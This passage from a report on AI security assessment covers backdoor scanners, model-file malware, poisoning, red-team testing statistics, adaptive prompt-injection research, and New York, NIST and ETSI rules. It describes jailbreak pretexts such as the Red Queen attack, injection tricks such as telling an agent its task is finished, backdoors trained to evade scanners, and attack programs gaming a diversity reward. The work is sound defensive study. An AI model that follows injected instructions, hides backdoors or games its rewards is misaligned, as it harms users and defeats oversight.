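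Khilar then trained eight more backdoored models as an attacker might, penalising whatever the method measures. The method failed on all eight, and the backdoors still worked every time. This matters more to an assessor than the method's 14 successes, because it suggests that an attacker who has read about a scanner may be able to avoid it. A scanner is still worth running, since many attackers will not take the trouble to evade it, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a careful attacker has not planted a backdoor.

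### Model files that run code

Ordinary security tools work much better against malicious code hidden in a downloaded model's files than against backdoors in its weights. Microsoft (2026) separates these backdoors from the hidden code, which runs as soon as the user loads the model. The code can run because some file formats store instructions for rebuilding the model along with its weights. Python's pickle format is the best-known example, and its instructions can start other programs. A scanner can look for such instructions without analyzing the model's behavior, and a company can avoid most of the problem by accepting only formats that store nothing but numbers and labels.

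Microsoft calls malware scanning and traditional software security the first line of defence here. Neither would find a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted, because the harmful command is not in the file as code and exists only once the model writes it. The damage can be the same as from malicious code in the file, because an agent may run whatever the model writes. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

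### Records, hashes and the supply chain

Neither prompts nor scanners can rule out a backdoor, so an assessor also has to ask where the model and its data came from. Tampering with a published model is cheap. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* ("The cost of poisoning AI is frighteningly low", 2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100.

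A company can detect a swapped copy of a model by checking its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. If the developer publishes the hash of the original, the company can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two. It should get the developer's hash from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. Software teams have made this check for decades, and it requires no knowledge of AI.

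A matching hash shows only that the company has the file the developer published. If the developer trained on 250 poisoned documents without noticing, the hash will still match. Lists of hashes from known malicious models also have limited use, because an attacker can change one weight and get a new hash. Krawczyk and colleagues discuss ways to measure how similar a new model or dataset is to known malicious ones, which would be harder to evade.

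An assessor would check the training records for poison added before publication. Customers wrote much of the text in the insurer's old claims, so an outsider can add to its assistant's training data by filing new ones. The assessor would ask how many examples one person can contribute, who can edit them afterwards, and whether the insurer keeps an exact copy of what it trained on. Limiting the number of examples per customer could help if an attack takes around 90, as it did in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. The saved copy would let investigators search for a suspicious phrase months later. European provisions also call for recording data sources and publishing hashes.

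Good records narrow the search for poisoned data and can show that a risk exists before anyone has found the trigger, so a vulnerability assessment has to cover records and the supply chain as well as the model's behaviour. Much of this work extends the origin checks that security teams already do for software to datasets and weights. Records do not prove that the data is clean, however. For a model trained on the open web, they may list millions of sites, and poison that reads like ordinary technical notes will not stand out.

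A company that rents its model has no files to hash or scan, so it has to rely on the provider for these checks. OWASP's advice to limit what a model may do still applies. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. An agent that cannot download and run scripts from unknown websites would be safe from their attack, whatever the trigger.

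## How an AI security test is run and what a clean result proves

In April 2026 three researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland released AVISE, a free program for testing the security of AI systems. A tester writes a separate test for each weakness, and the program loads the attacks, sends them to the target, judges the answers and writes a report. To demonstrate the program, the researchers ran one test on nine language models (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026, *AVISE*). They published the verdict on every conversation, so readers can see where a test like this goes wrong.

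### A test of nine models

A tester first decides what to test. The researchers tested only whether a user could talk a model into giving instructions for a crime. They ran the models on their own computer with no tools or customer files attached, so the results don't show whether a model would leak data. An insurer worried about leaks would write a different test and connect the testing program to its actual assistant, including the database.

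Lempinen and colleagues chose the Red Queen attack, in which the user pretends to be trying to prevent a crime. For example, a supposed teacher says that some students may be making a fake passport, asks how to stop them, and over several messages steers the model towards describing how the students would do it. They picked 25 of the 560 versions of the attack that an earlier paper had published. The 25 cover six crimes and five pretexts.

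The researchers ran all 25 attacks on each model in two ways. In one, the program sent the same messages whatever the model replied. In the other, a second language model could rewrite each message after the first to suit the previous reply. A small language model then classified whether the final answer contained harmful instructions, and the researchers read all 450 conversations to check its classifications. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 25.

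| Model | Fixed messages, human count | Rewritten messages, judge's count | Rewritten messages, human count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7 | 21 | 21 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 17 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
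| Total out of 225 | 19 | 113 | 108 |

A tester who used only the fixed messages would have reported that all three Llama models resisted every attack. With rewriting, 49 of the 75 attacks on them succeeded. The fixed messages failed mostly because the conversation wandered and the next message no longer made sense as a reply.

The choice of scenarios also made a large difference. With rewriting, posing as a police officer investigating counterfeit money worked on eight of the nine models, while posing as someone worried that a friend might clean up a crime scene worked on none. A tester who picked 25 other scenarios could have reported a very different percentage.

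### Judging the answers

With the fixed messages, the judge flagged 60 conversations as successful attacks, and the researchers agreed with only 16 of them. Twelve of the 13 successes it flagged against Nemotron Nano were false alarms, which made that model look like the worst of the nine. The judge was still right 79% of the time, because most attacks had failed and it usually recognised a failure. With the rewritten messages its accuracy was 92%, but it still ranked the two best models in the wrong order, putting Qwen 3.5 ahead of Nemotron Super when the human count had Nemotron Super ahead.

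Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for this kind of error. If *c* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, *f* is the share of failures it wrongly flags, and *a* is the true success rate, then on average:

> reported success rate = c × a + f × (1 − a)

In the fixed-message test, *c* was 84% and *f* was 21%. A model that never gave in (*a* = 0) would therefore have had a reported attack success rate of about 21%. The judge's errors can also differ between models. In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%.

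Several judge models are better than one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of three Anthropic models, counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. For data leaks, the tester can often search the answers for a planted secret instead of using a judge model, though this would miss a leak if the model paraphrased the file.

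AVISE's report contains the full conversations, the verdicts, and a language model's summary with suggested fixes. One published summary recommends, among other things, using keywords to block requests related to counterfeiting and explosives. This could also block a teacher asking out of genuine concern. The conversations are more valuable than the summary because other people can use them to recheck the verdicts.

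### Scans, benchmarks, penetration tests and red teaming

The Oulu demonstration was close to a benchmark, which gives several systems the same tasks so that people can compare the scores. A benchmark helps people choose between models, but it cannot reveal a weakness its designers did not think to test for.

A scan checks one system against a list of known weaknesses and is easy enough to repeat after every update. The free scanner garak, for instance, tests language models with attacks taken mostly from fixed collections. The newest models resist most such attacks. In the study of Anthropic's models, harmful requests disguised in fixed ways almost never worked on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. A recent model is therefore likely to pass a scan whether or not it has serious weaknesses.

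A penetration test is better for finding out how far an attacker can get through a weakness, and whether small gaps combine into a serious one, as they did in EchoLeak. But penetration testers may stop once they have found one way in.

Red teaming gives testers more freedom, so it is the method most likely to find a weakness that nobody has listed. Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as a kind of "existence proof" because it can show that an attack is possible without measuring how often it works. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that a red-team exercise in cybersecurity tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, whereas AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful answers. A customer who reads that a developer has "red-teamed" its model therefore cannot assume that anyone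 would notice a real attack.

### No successes in 300 tries

A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so one refusal is weak evidence, and even 25 tries leave a lot of doubt. The judge counted 2 successes in 25 tries against Qwen 3.5, and Lempinen and colleagues calculate that the true success rate could plausibly be from 2% to 25%. AVISE's reports include a warning when a test had fewer than 100 runs.

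Suppose the insurer has changed its chat assistant's instructions to stop it revealing other customers' files. The testers then try 300 times to get a file, and fail every time. If each try has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out is:

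> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. It could also be zero. (A quick way to get this upper bound is to divide 3 by the number of tries.) An attacker who makes 100 tries, each with a 1% chance, succeeds at least once with probability:

> 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 tries would succeed less than 5% of the time, the testers would need about 5,800 tries without a success. Some attackers try more than 100 times. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, also helped to analyse a public contest in hijacking AI agents. According to CAISI, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts, an average of roughly 600 each.

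### Tries that are not independent

The insurer's 300 tries might have been ten different messages, each sent 30 times. If a given message either always works or never does, the testers have in effect made only ten tries, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. Sending 300 different messages would be better, provided they differ in more than wording.

Experiments show that repeated attack attempts are often far from independent. CAISI tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five malicious tasks, such as forwarding a login code to a stranger. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate with 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. Some tasks must have been much harder than average, so repeating the attack helped less with them.

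VentureBeat reports a similar pattern from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Someone who read only the coding result could have wrongly concluded that the model was safe from injection.

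Because repeated tries raise the success rate, percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper which reported that its new jailbreak worked on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an older one. But the new method had 392 chances at each request and the older one had a single chance. They also tried Llama 2 7B on 160 supposedly harmful requests with no jailbreak at all. When they sent each request 50 times at a very random setting, the model complied at least once with 83% of them. (Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.)

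### Attackers who adapt

The 1% bound covers only attacks like the ones the testers tried. For each Llama model, 25 failed attacks with fixed messages gave an upper bound of about 11% on the success rate of such attacks, but an attacker that rewrote its messages succeeded about 65% of the time.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) both report that defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. In CAISI's tests, the best existing attack hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for that model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time, a weakness that repeating the old attacks would not have revealed. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the higher rate was not only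 due to tuning the attacks to the test.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

Developers often automate adaptive attacks by training one language model to attack another. They collect every injection that works and retrain the target to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to test whether the attacker with the most successes is the most useful, as this method seems to imply.

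Both programs attacked two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained each model separately on each collection, either by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without being hijacked, or by training it to imitate correct behaviour.

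They then tested the retrained models on 40 tasks from a different set, with three kinds of attack the models had not been trained on. Two of the three could rewrite an injection about 250 times per task. The table shows the number of tasks in which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the model. Its last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own attack program.

| Model and retraining | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
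| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In three of the four rows, training on PISmith's larger collection left the model easier to hijack than training on RL-Hammer's. Both models in each comparison were retrained, so the results do not show that retraining was worse than doing nothing. The evidence is also weaker than three rows out of four suggests, because chance could easily produce the gaps of one or two tasks, and the two collections for Llama-3.1-8B were nearly the same size. Only the difference between 11 and 19 is substantial, and with 40 tasks even that might be due to chance. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks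 had already worked against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

He et al. think that the attack programs had started repeating the same tricks. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by using that trick on every task. Both programs include a bonus for variety, but the bonus is based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their program could earn it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

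To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, and they grouped the descriptions into basic strategies. A language model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies accounted for attacks from another source. The score for RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE, which is given a bonus for strategies it has not used before, reached about 0.6. These results support the explanation, although the researchers designed the measure themselves and checked it against only one outside family of attacks.

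PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 injections on Qwen3-4B, yet training on it gave the best results in every row. So a large collection does no harm in itself if the attacks are varied. *AutoPI* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding machine-written attacks based on just two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. A plausible reason, given in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), is that the model learns to recognise the attacker's templates instead of learning that outside text must not override the user's task.

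An assessor should therefore ask how many different techniques worked, and treat "7,132 successful injections" as a count of messages. Some developers already aim for variety. The automated red-teamer described in *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, is meant not to settle into a single style of attack. But there is no agreed way to count techniques, and *AutoPI* notes that each research team measures variety with its own list. Testers can at least leave some techniques out of their report and use those to check whether a repair works on attacks the developer has not seen.

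### From a finding to a severity score

Most security teams rate their findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In the current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical". The score describes severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

The base part of the score describes the vulnerability itself, including whether an attacker needs an account and how much data could leak. Other parts adjust for whether attackers are using the flaw and how much the affected system matters to a particular organisation. NVD supplies only the base part, so a company that copies its score leaves out its own circumstances. If a vendor announces a flaw without details, NVD assumes the worst and scores it 10.

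The base score also does not include an attack success rate. A prompt that works once in 100 tries and one that works nearly every time could get the same score. Testers should report the number of tries and successes beside the score, along with the technique, the version of the system and what the attacker obtained.

They should also keep results for different harms separate. The five malicious tasks in CAISI's test ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious script was serious and likely to succeed, while stealing files succeeded less often but could do great damage. The 57% average is little help in deciding which to prevent first.

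The insurer's risk team can now use the clean result from earlier. It had put the chance of a serious attempt at one half and the cost of a leak at $2 million. If a serious attacker makes 100 tries, the highest expected loss that the test cannot rule out is:

> 0.50 × 0.63 × $2,000,000 = $630,000 per year

This is an upper limit, and the real figure may be far lower. With 3,000 clean tries instead of 300, the limit would fall to about $95,000. The team can compare these limits with the $300,000 a year that the restricted database connection would cost.

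### Whether the security test belongs inside a safety assessment

Khlaaf, in a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, objects to judging AI by security scores at all. Security work protects a system from attackers, while safety work keeps the system from harming people and their surroundings. CVSS and similar methods rate individual vulnerabilities, but an AI system can do serious harm without a vulnerability or an attacker. Her examples include a skin-cancer classifier that misses tumours on darker skin because its training data contained too few of them, a flaw that even a perfect security test would not find.

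She concludes that a safety assessment should come first and cover one particular use of the system, because a model that is safe for writing advertisements may be dangerous in a hospital. The assessors list everything that could cause harm in that setting, including attacks. Threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how, then becomes part of the safety assessment.

This argument is convincing against treating a good security score as proof that a system is safe, but less so against a separate vulnerability assessment, because a threat model is reasoning and still needs evidence from the actual system. Khlaaf herself says that organisations usually split risk assessments among specialists in safety, security, engineering, policy and law. The security specialists can run their own test and report it separately, and all the specialists can still make the final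 decision together. Her paper also does not explain how to estimate the likelihood of a harm, and for deliberate attacks a measured success rate provides part of that estimate.

A broad assessment can also hide that nobody ran a test, which the wording of NIST's RA-3 arguably allows. But security testers working alone may choose easy tests that are of little use to the organization, such as checking whether an insurer's assistant refuses to explain how to make a pipe bomb.

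The two teams can avoid this if the risk assessors choose the harms and the testers try to cause them. Suppose the insurer's assessors worry that the assistant will reveal another customer's file or wrongly tell customers that their claims are not covered. The security testers can work on the first harm. For the second, claims staff would have to ask ordinary questions and check the answers against the policies. If the assistant leaks nothing but gets one claim in twenty wrong, the insurer should delay the launch despite the clean security test.

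## New York and NIST extend existing controls to AI

The insurer may not need a new control to get its assistant tested. The assistant is a computer system, so a regulator could apply the security rules the insurer already follows for its other systems. New York's financial regulator and NIST have both taken this approach, while a European standard sets a separate requirement for AI security testing.

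### New York's rule for financial companies

New York's cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR Part 500, applies to banks, insurers and other companies that hold a financial licence from the state. It took effect in 2017, but most of its present wording on testing comes from the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023). The rule has separate sections for the three activities compared here:

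- Section 500.9 requires a risk assessment, which the company must update at least once a year and whenever a change in its business or technology materially changes its risk.
- Section 500.14 requires awareness training for all personnel at least once a year. The training has to cover social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away money or access.
- Section 500.5, on vulnerability management, requires a penetration test at least once a year, from both inside and outside the company's systems. It also requires automated scans, "a manual review of systems not covered by such scans", and timely repairs. The risk assessment determines how often to scan, but the company must also scan promptly after any material change to a system.

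A good risk assessment does not make up for a missing penetration test. Each April, a company's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must either certify that the company materially complied with the rule or list every section it did not materially comply with. The company must keep the supporting records for five years.

The 2023 amendment also widened the search for vulnerabilities. Section 500.5 had called for scans or reviews designed to find "publicly known" vulnerabilities, and the amendment removed those two words. This matters for AI because no public list covers the prompts that could make a particular insurer's assistant reveal a file.

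While preparing the amendment, the department considered adding sections on AI and large language models but declined. It expected companies to cover AI in their existing risk assessments and security programmes. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the department also said it would keep watching the subject and might amend the rule later.

### Attackers' AI and the company's own AI

In October 2024 the department sent companies a letter on how to apply the rule to AI. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Industry Letter* (2024) summarises the four risks in the letter. Two come from attackers who use AI to trick employees with convincing fake voices, videos and messages, or to attack computer systems faster and on a larger scale. The other two come from a company's own AI, which may need large amounts of private information and make the company depend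 on more suppliers.

Defending against attackers who use AI requires different measures from securing a company's own AI. CodeWall used an AI program to get into Lilli, but the flaw was an ordinary one that a skilled person could have exploited by hand. EchoLeak exploited a weakness in the victim's AI assistant through an email that anyone could have typed, so the attacker needed no AI. Better web testing and faster repairs help against attacks like CodeWall's but do little for an assistant that follows instructions in strangers' emails.

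Much of the October advice concerned attackers' use of AI. The department wanted training to cover deepfakes and encouraged companies to use login methods that a fake voice or face cannot defeat. Alston & Bird reports that risk assessments should also include potential vulnerabilities in a company's own AI applications. The department encouraged companies to watch for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract private information. McDermott Will & Emery's *NYDFS Issues Letter Highlighting Cybersecurity Risks of AI* adds that employees who work with AI should learn to leave private information out of their prompts.

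This advice deals with AI vulnerabilities mainly through risk assessment. None of the three law firms mentions an instruction to include AI in the penetration tests and scans that section 500.5 requires. Monitoring queries catches an attack in progress, but a test could find the weakness before launch. Section 500.5 may well require such a test anyway, because the department wrote the letter to apply existing duties, not to limit them.

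On 21 May 2026 the department issued two more letters in response to frontier models, the most capable AI models. It was concerned that some of these models make it much faster to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026). Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks from Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the likely cause was Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of unknown software flaws. The department urged companies to update their risk assessments, repair known flaws faster, map the suppliers they depend on, and check whether their logs and alerts are good enough.

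Nearly all of this advice concerns AI used by attackers. The main exception is to test AI-written code, with human oversight where appropriate, before using it in live systems. The advice to repair flaws faster is sensible, since a company that scans monthly learns of a newly published flaw about 15 days late on average, and weekly scans would cut the delay to three or four days. But even hourly scans would not reveal that an assistant gives out customers' files if they never include a request for one.

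The 2024 and 2026 letters impose no new legal requirements, but companies would be unwise to ignore them, because the department has cited earlier industry letters in consent orders, which are settlements with companies it accuses of breaking the rule.

### Applying the rule to the insurer's assistant

Suppose the insurer has a New York licence. Its assistant fits the rule's definition of an information system, which covers almost any organised set of electronic resources for processing or sharing information. The rule defines penetration testing partly as an attempt to "circumvent or defeat the security features" of such a system. A tester who gets the assistant to reveal another customer's file has defeated a security feature, so a good annual test would include trying to do this.

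The clause on manual review is another reason to test. If a scanner cannot examine how the model behaves, somebody arguably has to do so by hand. The insurer could reply that the scanner covered the assistant by checking the server it runs on, and that the clause applies only to whole systems that scans miss. An examiner might reject this argument, but the wording permits it.

Examiners can at least find out what the insurer tested by comparing its inventory of information systems with the scope of its latest penetration test. Section 500.13 requires a complete inventory, and the October letter advised companies to identify the systems that rely on AI. If the assistant is in the inventory but outside the scope of the test, the insurer will need to justify leaving it out.

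If the insurer rents its model and sends customers' files to the provider, section 500.11 also requires it to set minimum security practices for the provider and assess the provider periodically. In practice this often means contracts and questionnaires, which work only if the provider knows about its own problems. The three providers in which Dragos found intruders did not know the intruders were there.

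When section 500.5 is applied to AI, its exemptions still hold. A company is exempt if it has fewer than 20 employees and contractors, less than $7.5 million in annual revenue, or less than $15 million in assets, though it must still assess its risks and train its staff. A ten-person insurance broker could therefore connect a rented chat assistant to all its customers' files, and section 500.5 would not require it to test the assistant. The exemption makes sense for a small office with a few laptops, but the harm an assistant can do depends more on the files it can open than on the number of employees.

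### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is extending its controls by writing overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular kind of system. An overlay selects controls, adds guidance and fills in details that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan. In *COSAiS Use Cases*, NIST says it took this approach because AI security is closely tied to the security of the computers on which the AI runs, and because many organisations already use these controls. NIST thinks organisations can manage AI risk "using methods similar to those required for any type of software".

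NIST plans overlays for generative AI (such as chat assistants), predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In October 2026 it renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems to follow the executive order on terminology.

In January, NIST (2026) issued the most detailed document so far, an outline for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify. In one of its two examples, a company uses AI to screen job applicants' CVs and later updates the model based on the results of interviews and hires. NIST assumes that the company already has the standard SP 800-53 controls for a system of moderate importance, and works through 11 sample controls.

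NIST keeps RA-5, its control for vulnerability scanning, and specifies scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline (the steps that prepare data and train the model), and at intervals based on the risk assessment. It also advises organisations to adapt their tools to components that ordinary systems lack, such as machine-learning libraries and model files.

SA-11(2) adds threat modelling and vulnerability analysis by the developers, who are supposed to track weaknesses in the model, its data and their tools from development to deployment. A company that buys its model would need the vendor to do this work, but the vendor may not know which databases the company will connect to it.

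NIST left the basic requirement of all 11 controls unchanged. It added guidance to each and scanning times to RA-5. However, six of the 11, including SA-11(2), are not among the standard controls for moderate-impact systems, so extending existing practice would still mean new work for many organisations.

The configuration controls are a good argument for extending existing controls to AI. NIST wants an organisation's record of approved settings to include the model's configuration, and warns that minor changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. Similar advice for chat assistants would have given McKinsey a reason to keep a trusted copy of Lilli's prompts and review every change to them, using only ordinary configuration management.

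### Which attacks each control addresses

NIST labels each sample control with identifiers for the attacks it considers relevant. The identifiers come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's list of the known types of attack on AI, which includes 15 for predictive AI.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Sample controls that NIST matches to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
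| Targeted poisoning | Plants training data that makes the model get particular cases wrong | RA-5; baseline configuration |
| Model poisoning, to corrupt results | Alters the model itself | RA-5; baseline configuration; detecting unauthorised commands |
| Model poisoning, to make the model unusable | Alters the model itself | Least privilege |
| Model poisoning, through the supply chain | Alters a model before the victim obtains it | SA-11(2) |
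| Data poisoning, to make the model unusable | Plants training data that ruins its performance | Least privilege; SA-11(2) |
| Evasion | Changes an input so that the model misjudges it | SA-11(2); impact analyses; quality metrics; reuse of threat information |
| Model extraction | Copies the model, or learns how it is built, from its answers | Preventing exfiltration; denial-of-service monitoring; automated monitoring |
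| Reconstruction, membership inference and property inference (three attacks) | Learns about the training data | Preventing exfiltration |
| Backdoor poisoning and clean-label backdoor (two attacks) | Plants behaviour that a trigger sets off | None |
| Clean-label poisoning | Poisons the data without changing its labels | None |
| Black-box evasion | Changes inputs without seeing inside the model | None |
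| Energy-latency | Sends inputs that waste computing power or time | None |

NIST matches RA-5 to only two of the 15 attacks, targeted poisoning and one form of model poisoning. It does not match RA-5 to evasion, backdoors, model extraction or the three attacks that reveal training data.

The two matches are also slightly odd, because an ordinary scanner cannot detect poison in a dataset or a model's weights. NIST may mean that scanning would find an outdated library or unprotected server that an attacker could use to reach the data or weights. Testing for evasion is much more direct. In the recruitment example, testers could take 200 CVs, add hidden text praising the candidate to a copy of each, and count how many copies score higher than the originals. If 60 do, the company has a problem that a list of outdated software would not reveal.

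NIST discusses tests for the extraction of training data under SC-7(10), the control for preventing information from leaving a system. It suggests looking for places where an attacker could feed in data that helps to extract more, and testing more often when the data is sensitive. An organisation that expects RA-5 to cover all its AI testing could easily overlook these tests.

These labels are provisional, though. The 11 controls are examples, and NIST proposes to include 48 more, such as penetration testing and records of where components came from. Some of the labels don't fit their controls well. For example, the guidance on automated monitoring describes detecting poisoning and evasion, but its only label is for model extraction. NIST also invited suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 lacks, so it has not ruled out adding a new one.

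NIST has not published a full draft. It originally aimed to publish one early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but the January outline set a new target of June 2026 at the latest. In early December, NIST still listed the outline as the project's latest overlay document. It expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft update of its list of attacks, with a new index for attacks on AI agents.

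### What a vulnerability scanner can match

A conventional vulnerability scanner identifies the software on a machine and its version, then checks them against a list of known flaws. Suppose the insurer runs its own model with SGLang, the program that an intruder exploited at NEAR AI. If the scanner finds a version that the CVE catalogue lists as vulnerable, it reports the flaw, and the insurer installs the update.

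These scans are worth running for any AI system. But the insurer could scan 400 pieces of software, update the nine that are out of date and file a clean report, while its assistant still disclosed a customer's file in 30 of 100 attempts to obtain it. The report would be accurate, and the insurer could use it as evidence that it had run the scans required by RA-5 and section 500.5.

There is no accepted catalogue of weaknesses in AI models, so the scanner has nothing to match the assistant's behaviour against. CVE and the small AI Vulnerability Database do not fill this gap. Vassilev and colleagues describe types of attack, which helps a tester decide what to try, but a scanner cannot look up a category as broad as "evasion". They also say their terms are a starting point and "not intended to be exhaustive".

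A catalogue of model weaknesses would be hard to build, even if everyone agreed to share what they found. A typical software entry names a product and the versions affected, but a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and any further training by the customer. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted injection in one of Anthropic's test settings but not in another. A single entry listing the model as either vulnerable to injection or safe would be wrong for one of those settings, and dangerous if it said the model was safe.

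A list of attack prompts, like those garak uses, would be easier to compile. It would make testing cheaper and help testers compare results, but they would still need a person or program that adapts to the model's replies.

The lack of a catalogue is therefore a serious objection to relying on scans, but a much weaker one to extending existing controls in general, because penetration testers do not need a list of known flaws. Section 500.5 already requires a penetration test, and NIST proposes to include one in its overlay. The extension could work well if those testers attack the model, but an organisation that extends only its scans will mostly find more outdated libraries.

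### The case against another framework

In its guidance on AI security risk assessment, Microsoft argues for extending existing controls to AI. It surveyed 28 organisations and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and that many wanted guidance. Microsoft adapted the 2013 edition of ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, "instead of adding yet another framework". Companies that already follow ISO 27001 or SP 800-53 can fit the advice into their current work.

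With a second framework, the insurer would need another inventory, another set of records and perhaps another auditor, and its security staff would have less time for repairs. The tests could also get worse, because two separate teams might miss a leak like EchoLeak, which combined weaknesses in the model and in the web page.

The OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, similarly tells its examiners not to treat AI as "a separate and distinct risk category" in its framework for examining banks' use of AI (OCC, 2026). AI can increase operational, compliance or credit risk, and banks should manage it as part of those risks. The framework also lists cybersecurity and testing among its 16 components, and treats testing as a source of evidence that controls work. This approach is compatible with requiring AI-specific tests.

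Microsoft's guidance has a familiar structure, but it also includes much that is specific to AI. It recommends checking datasets against their cryptographic hashes, keeping a full copy of the data behind each model, and choosing models under the adverse conditions they are likely to meet in use. A company that followed this advice would be doing much of what a separate AI assessment would require. Some details need updating. Microsoft's starting table rates poisoning as unlikely and hard to exploit, which is harder to defend now that Souly and colleagues have poisoned models with 250 documents. An organisation should replace such ratings with evidence about its own system.

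The survey also weakens the argument that existing frameworks are enough. The organisations included Fortune 500 companies and governments, many of which presumably already had security programmes. They cared about securing AI but did not know how, and they would not have learned by adding the words "and AI systems" to their old controls.

The main weakness of the New York letters and the NIST outline is that an insurer could update its risk assessment, teach its staff about deepfakes and scan after every change of model without ever testing whether its assistant can be made to reveal a customer's file. The department could prevent this with one more letter stating that the annual penetration test must include any AI that can reach customers' private information. NIST could add tests of the model's behaviour to the wording of RA-5 or CA-8. Either change would give auditors something specific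 to ask for without creating another framework.

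## The European standard that separates training, risk assessment and testing

In December 2025 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), which requires companies to test the AI itself. Neither the New York letters nor NIST's outline states this requirement explicitly. The standard has 13 principles that cover the life of an AI system from design to disposal. Training, risk management and testing come under separate principles, so a company that has trained its staff and assessed its risks still has to test.

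### From a UK code to a European standard

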